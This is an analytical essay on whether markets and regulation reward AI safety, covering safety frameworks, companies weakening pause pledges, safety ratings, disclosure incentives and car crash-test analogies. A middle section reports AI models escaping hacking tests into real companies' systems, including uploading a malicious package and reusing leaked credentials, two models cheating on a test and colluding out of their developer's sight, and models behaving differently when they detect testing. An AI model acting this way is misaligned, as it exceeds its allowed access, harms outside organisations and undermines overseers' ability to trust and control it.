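The model is much simpler than the AI industry. It has one race with one winner, and as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, a disaster hurts every team equally. Real companies release models every few months, so a company that falls behind can catch up, which weakens the pressure to cut corners. But a shared disaster may not restrain them much. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), companies race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, as long as the winner gains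 a big enough advantage, because waiting doesn't protect a company from a catastrophe that a rival causes.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why customers might do little to reward safety. Most buyers can't judge a complex AI model, any more than passengers can judge aviation software, so AI safety is a credence good, like privacy. Buyers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but that doesn't help if the accident is irreversible. Developers may also misjudge their own models.

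Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability law and market pressure have together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. They acknowledge that the first company to enter a market often doesn't win it, and say their analysis covers one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

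### How safety frameworks spread

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, in which developers publish which risks they test for and what they will do if those risks appear. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That September, Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It consisted of if-then promises, such as adding stricter safeguards if a model could help people make biological weapons.

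Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight set conditions for halting its development.

Rivals clearly copied each other, but it is less clear that they did so to win customers. Governments organised the Seoul summit, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require similar documents.

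Some products also changed. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says that some other companies have since built similar ones. Anthropic describes the cost of its safeguards at this level as reasonable but doubts that it could afford the next levels alone. It cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

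### How companies rewrote their promises

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) says the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to stop training a model that became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now ties its promises to what competitors do. The table summarises the July version, which applies mainly to models that can automate AI research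 or greatly speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| All competitors at this level have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
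| Careless competitors are close behind | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The third row is a written version of the race to the top, limited to improvements that require little sacrifice. Anthropic makes no firm promise for the situation in the last row, where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a reasonable reading of the race model, in which restraint by one team achieves little. But it also implies that setting a good example isn't enough to make rivals follow when safety is expensive. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at the company, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if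 others did not make similar commitments. Customers who took the original pledge as binding had therefore misunderstood it, which is an easy mistake because few people read such a promise in full.

Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they finish. Unlike a used-car seller who knows which cars are lemons, Anthropic therefore can't be sure how risky its own models are.

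### What independent ratings measure

Buyers can compare AI developers using the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against racing to build ever more powerful AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Scores run from 0 to 4, like American college grades.

Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. No company got more than a C− for its plans to prevent AI from causing a global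 catastrophe.

The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. They called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Anthropic still ranked first, partly because it publishes more than its rivals and has a more established framework.

The ranking is useful for comparing what companies disclose and how they govern themselves, but eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs. Each reviewer chose how to weigh the evidence, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't reproduce the result. Evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, before the public learned that several companies' models had broken into real computer systems.

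### Models that broke into real systems

Developers test whether their models can hack by having them attack practice targets that are normally cut off from the internet. In the summer of 2026, four companies admitted that models had got out of these tests and into other organisations' systems.

| Company | What its models entered | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | OpenAI disclosed it first |
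| Anthropic | Outside systems, in four incidents | Anthropic reported three in July and a fourth in September |
| Meta | One company | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Google confirmed it on 18 September |

Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI models tried to cheat on a hacking test and used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. The tests at Meta and Anthropic were connected to the internet because someone had set them up wrongly.

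The most serious of Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the model found a working connection and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library that programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

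In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. By September Anthropic had decided that it should not have relied on Claude's own account. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a replica of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic had not found a problem this serious in its checks before release, so it could not have told customers about it.

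### Why the company that reports more may not have more

The number of incidents a company reports is the number that happened, multiplied by the share it finds and the share of those it publishes. Anthropic's four reported incidents therefore don't necessarily mean it is less safe than Meta, which reported one. Suppose one company has five incidents, finds 80 percent of them and publishes all it finds. It reports four. Another has 20, finds a quarter and publishes one in five of those, so it reports one. The second company looks safer, although it had four times as many incidents.

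The number of incidents Anthropic found depended on which records it searched. It began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first review, of 141,006 test runs, found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR to investigate, Anthropic found a batch it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

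Google learned at the end of July that its Gemini model had broken into three other companies, but thought the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The break-ins became public seven weeks later. Customers who compared AI companies' reported incidents in August would have found none for Google.

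The four companies also share a contractor. According to a news report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Irregular, a firm that runs hacking tests, ran Google's tests and was involved in the incidents at the other three companies. A company that had Irregular run fewer tests would have had fewer chances of an incident, regardless of how safe its models were.

If customers and journalists treat a high count of reported problems as a sign of danger, companies have a reason not to look for problems. Requiring every company to report would remove some of the advantage of a low count, but a company could still report fewer problems by searching less. A Senate letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal disclosure rules for tests of advanced models, and standards for testing and containment.

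### Do buyers pay for safety?

Customers buy safety and performance together in a single model, so it is hard to tell what they pay for safety. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a rare case in which a safety policy itself was at issue. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

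In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Whichever view prevails, the government, a very large customer, treated the developer's control over its model as a defect.

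Consumers seem to have reacted the other way. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused the Pentagon's demands. The surge resembles the one Signal had in January 2021, when downloads soared but hardly anyone left WhatsApp. Anthropic's may have lasted longer, because people can change AI assistants without persuading their friends to move. But a download chart doesn't show how many people kept using the app or paid for it.

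The dispute was also unusually visible, and people could take Anthropic's side without knowing anything about its tests or filters. The same article reported that Anthropic was loosening its safety pledge, which someone who downloaded Claude to reward a principled company may not have noticed.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in October 2026, gives some idea of how much performance a model loses when it is made safer. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement and left the safer version still far better at hacking.

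Removing some dangerous skill does not seem to have hurt Kimi's standing. By 3 December it led the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on an index of general ability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That suggests a developer can remove some dangerous skill and still lead the rankings that buyers watch. It doesn't show that anyone chose Kimi because of the removal. People who download the model can also train it further, so they may be able to restore what Moonshot took out.

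### Who can check a safety claim

Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see how a company trains its models, how it uses them internally or what it decides not to release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outside evaluators access to their internal work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access like an employee's, and likened them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

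*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators have much better access than TRUSTe, which mostly relied on what websites told it. But the developers still choose their evaluators and set the terms of access, whereas bank examiners answer to a regulator that the bank can't dismiss. The field is also small. METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks, works inside both companies and is investigating Anthropic's incidents, so anything METR tends to miss could affect several checks at once.

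Anthropic's framework also provides for outside experts to review its risk reports and publish their disagreements. In February 2026 the company said its current models did not yet require such a review. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether they worked.

State laws require some checks. The table draws on *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments-industry publication The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

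| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York | January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar rules, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. But the developer writes the framework, so it has a reason to promise less. American deception law has the same weakness, because it works best against companies that make specific claims. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets the California and European rules, and said its main framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic has a separate compliance document too. If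 regulators enforce only these documents, the more ambitious promises will remain voluntary.

The laws may also miss incidents like those of 2026. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so it may not cover a case where a model breaks into a company's systems during a test and hurts nobody. New York's fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

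### What crash tests did for cars

Car safety was once as hard to judge as AI safety is now, because buyers can't see in a showroom how well a car will protect them in a crash. Outside laboratories solved much of the problem by crashing every model in the same way and publishing the results. When the European programme Euro NCAP released its first ratings in 1997, manufacturers protested that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Volvo earned four stars within months. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover had stopped making it by the end of the year.

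The ratings also predict deaths in real crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that drivers of cars with its top rating in a frontal test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating. Buyers could compare cars by their stars without understanding engineering or trusting the manufacturer.

Even so, manufacturers improved what the laboratories measured. In 2012 the Institute began a crash test of the front corner on the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned top marks on the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

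AI models would be harder to rate than cars. A crash laboratory can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer, but evaluators need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model. Crashes are common enough that researchers can check whether the ratings work, but nobody has data on the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Developers also update models far more often than manufacturers redesign cars.

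A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. When Anthropic recreated its Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about inferring their real-world behaviour from the test.

### Harm to people who are not customers

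The main difference from privacy is who gets hurt. When an app leaks someone's details, the victim is often the person who chose the app, so better information could lead them to choose another. Severe harm from AI would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from its developer. Askell and colleagues give the example of a major AI disaster affecting a large part of society. The break-ins of 2026 were a milder case of harm to outsiders, since the developers were running the tests and the owners of the systems had no part in them.

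Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $100 million a year and prevents an average of $1 billion a year in harm, of which 2 percent would fall on its customers. The benefit to society is ten times the cost, but the customers' share is worth only $20 million, so they would not pay for the safeguard even if they understood the risk perfectly. By contrast, in the earlier example of the encrypted messenger, half of the benefit went to the person who installed it.

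Lawsuits by victims could make up part of the difference, but only up to what the company can pay. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, others bear nine tenths of the loss. Askell and colleagues add that people in companies care about more than profit, which generally pushes companies towards safety. Profit alone doesn't easily explain Anthropic's position on weapons and surveillance, which hurt the company. But a developer's staff can't make rivals share their concern.

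Cars have the same problem with pedestrians. Euro NCAP has tested how cars injure pedestrians since 1997, but at first it published the result as a separate score. Protection for people inside cars improved quickly, while pedestrian protection lagged for years. European law began to set minimum standards for it in 2005, and in 2009 Euro NCAP started counting it towards a car's overall stars, so a manufacturer could no longer earn the top rating by protecting only the people who buy its cars.
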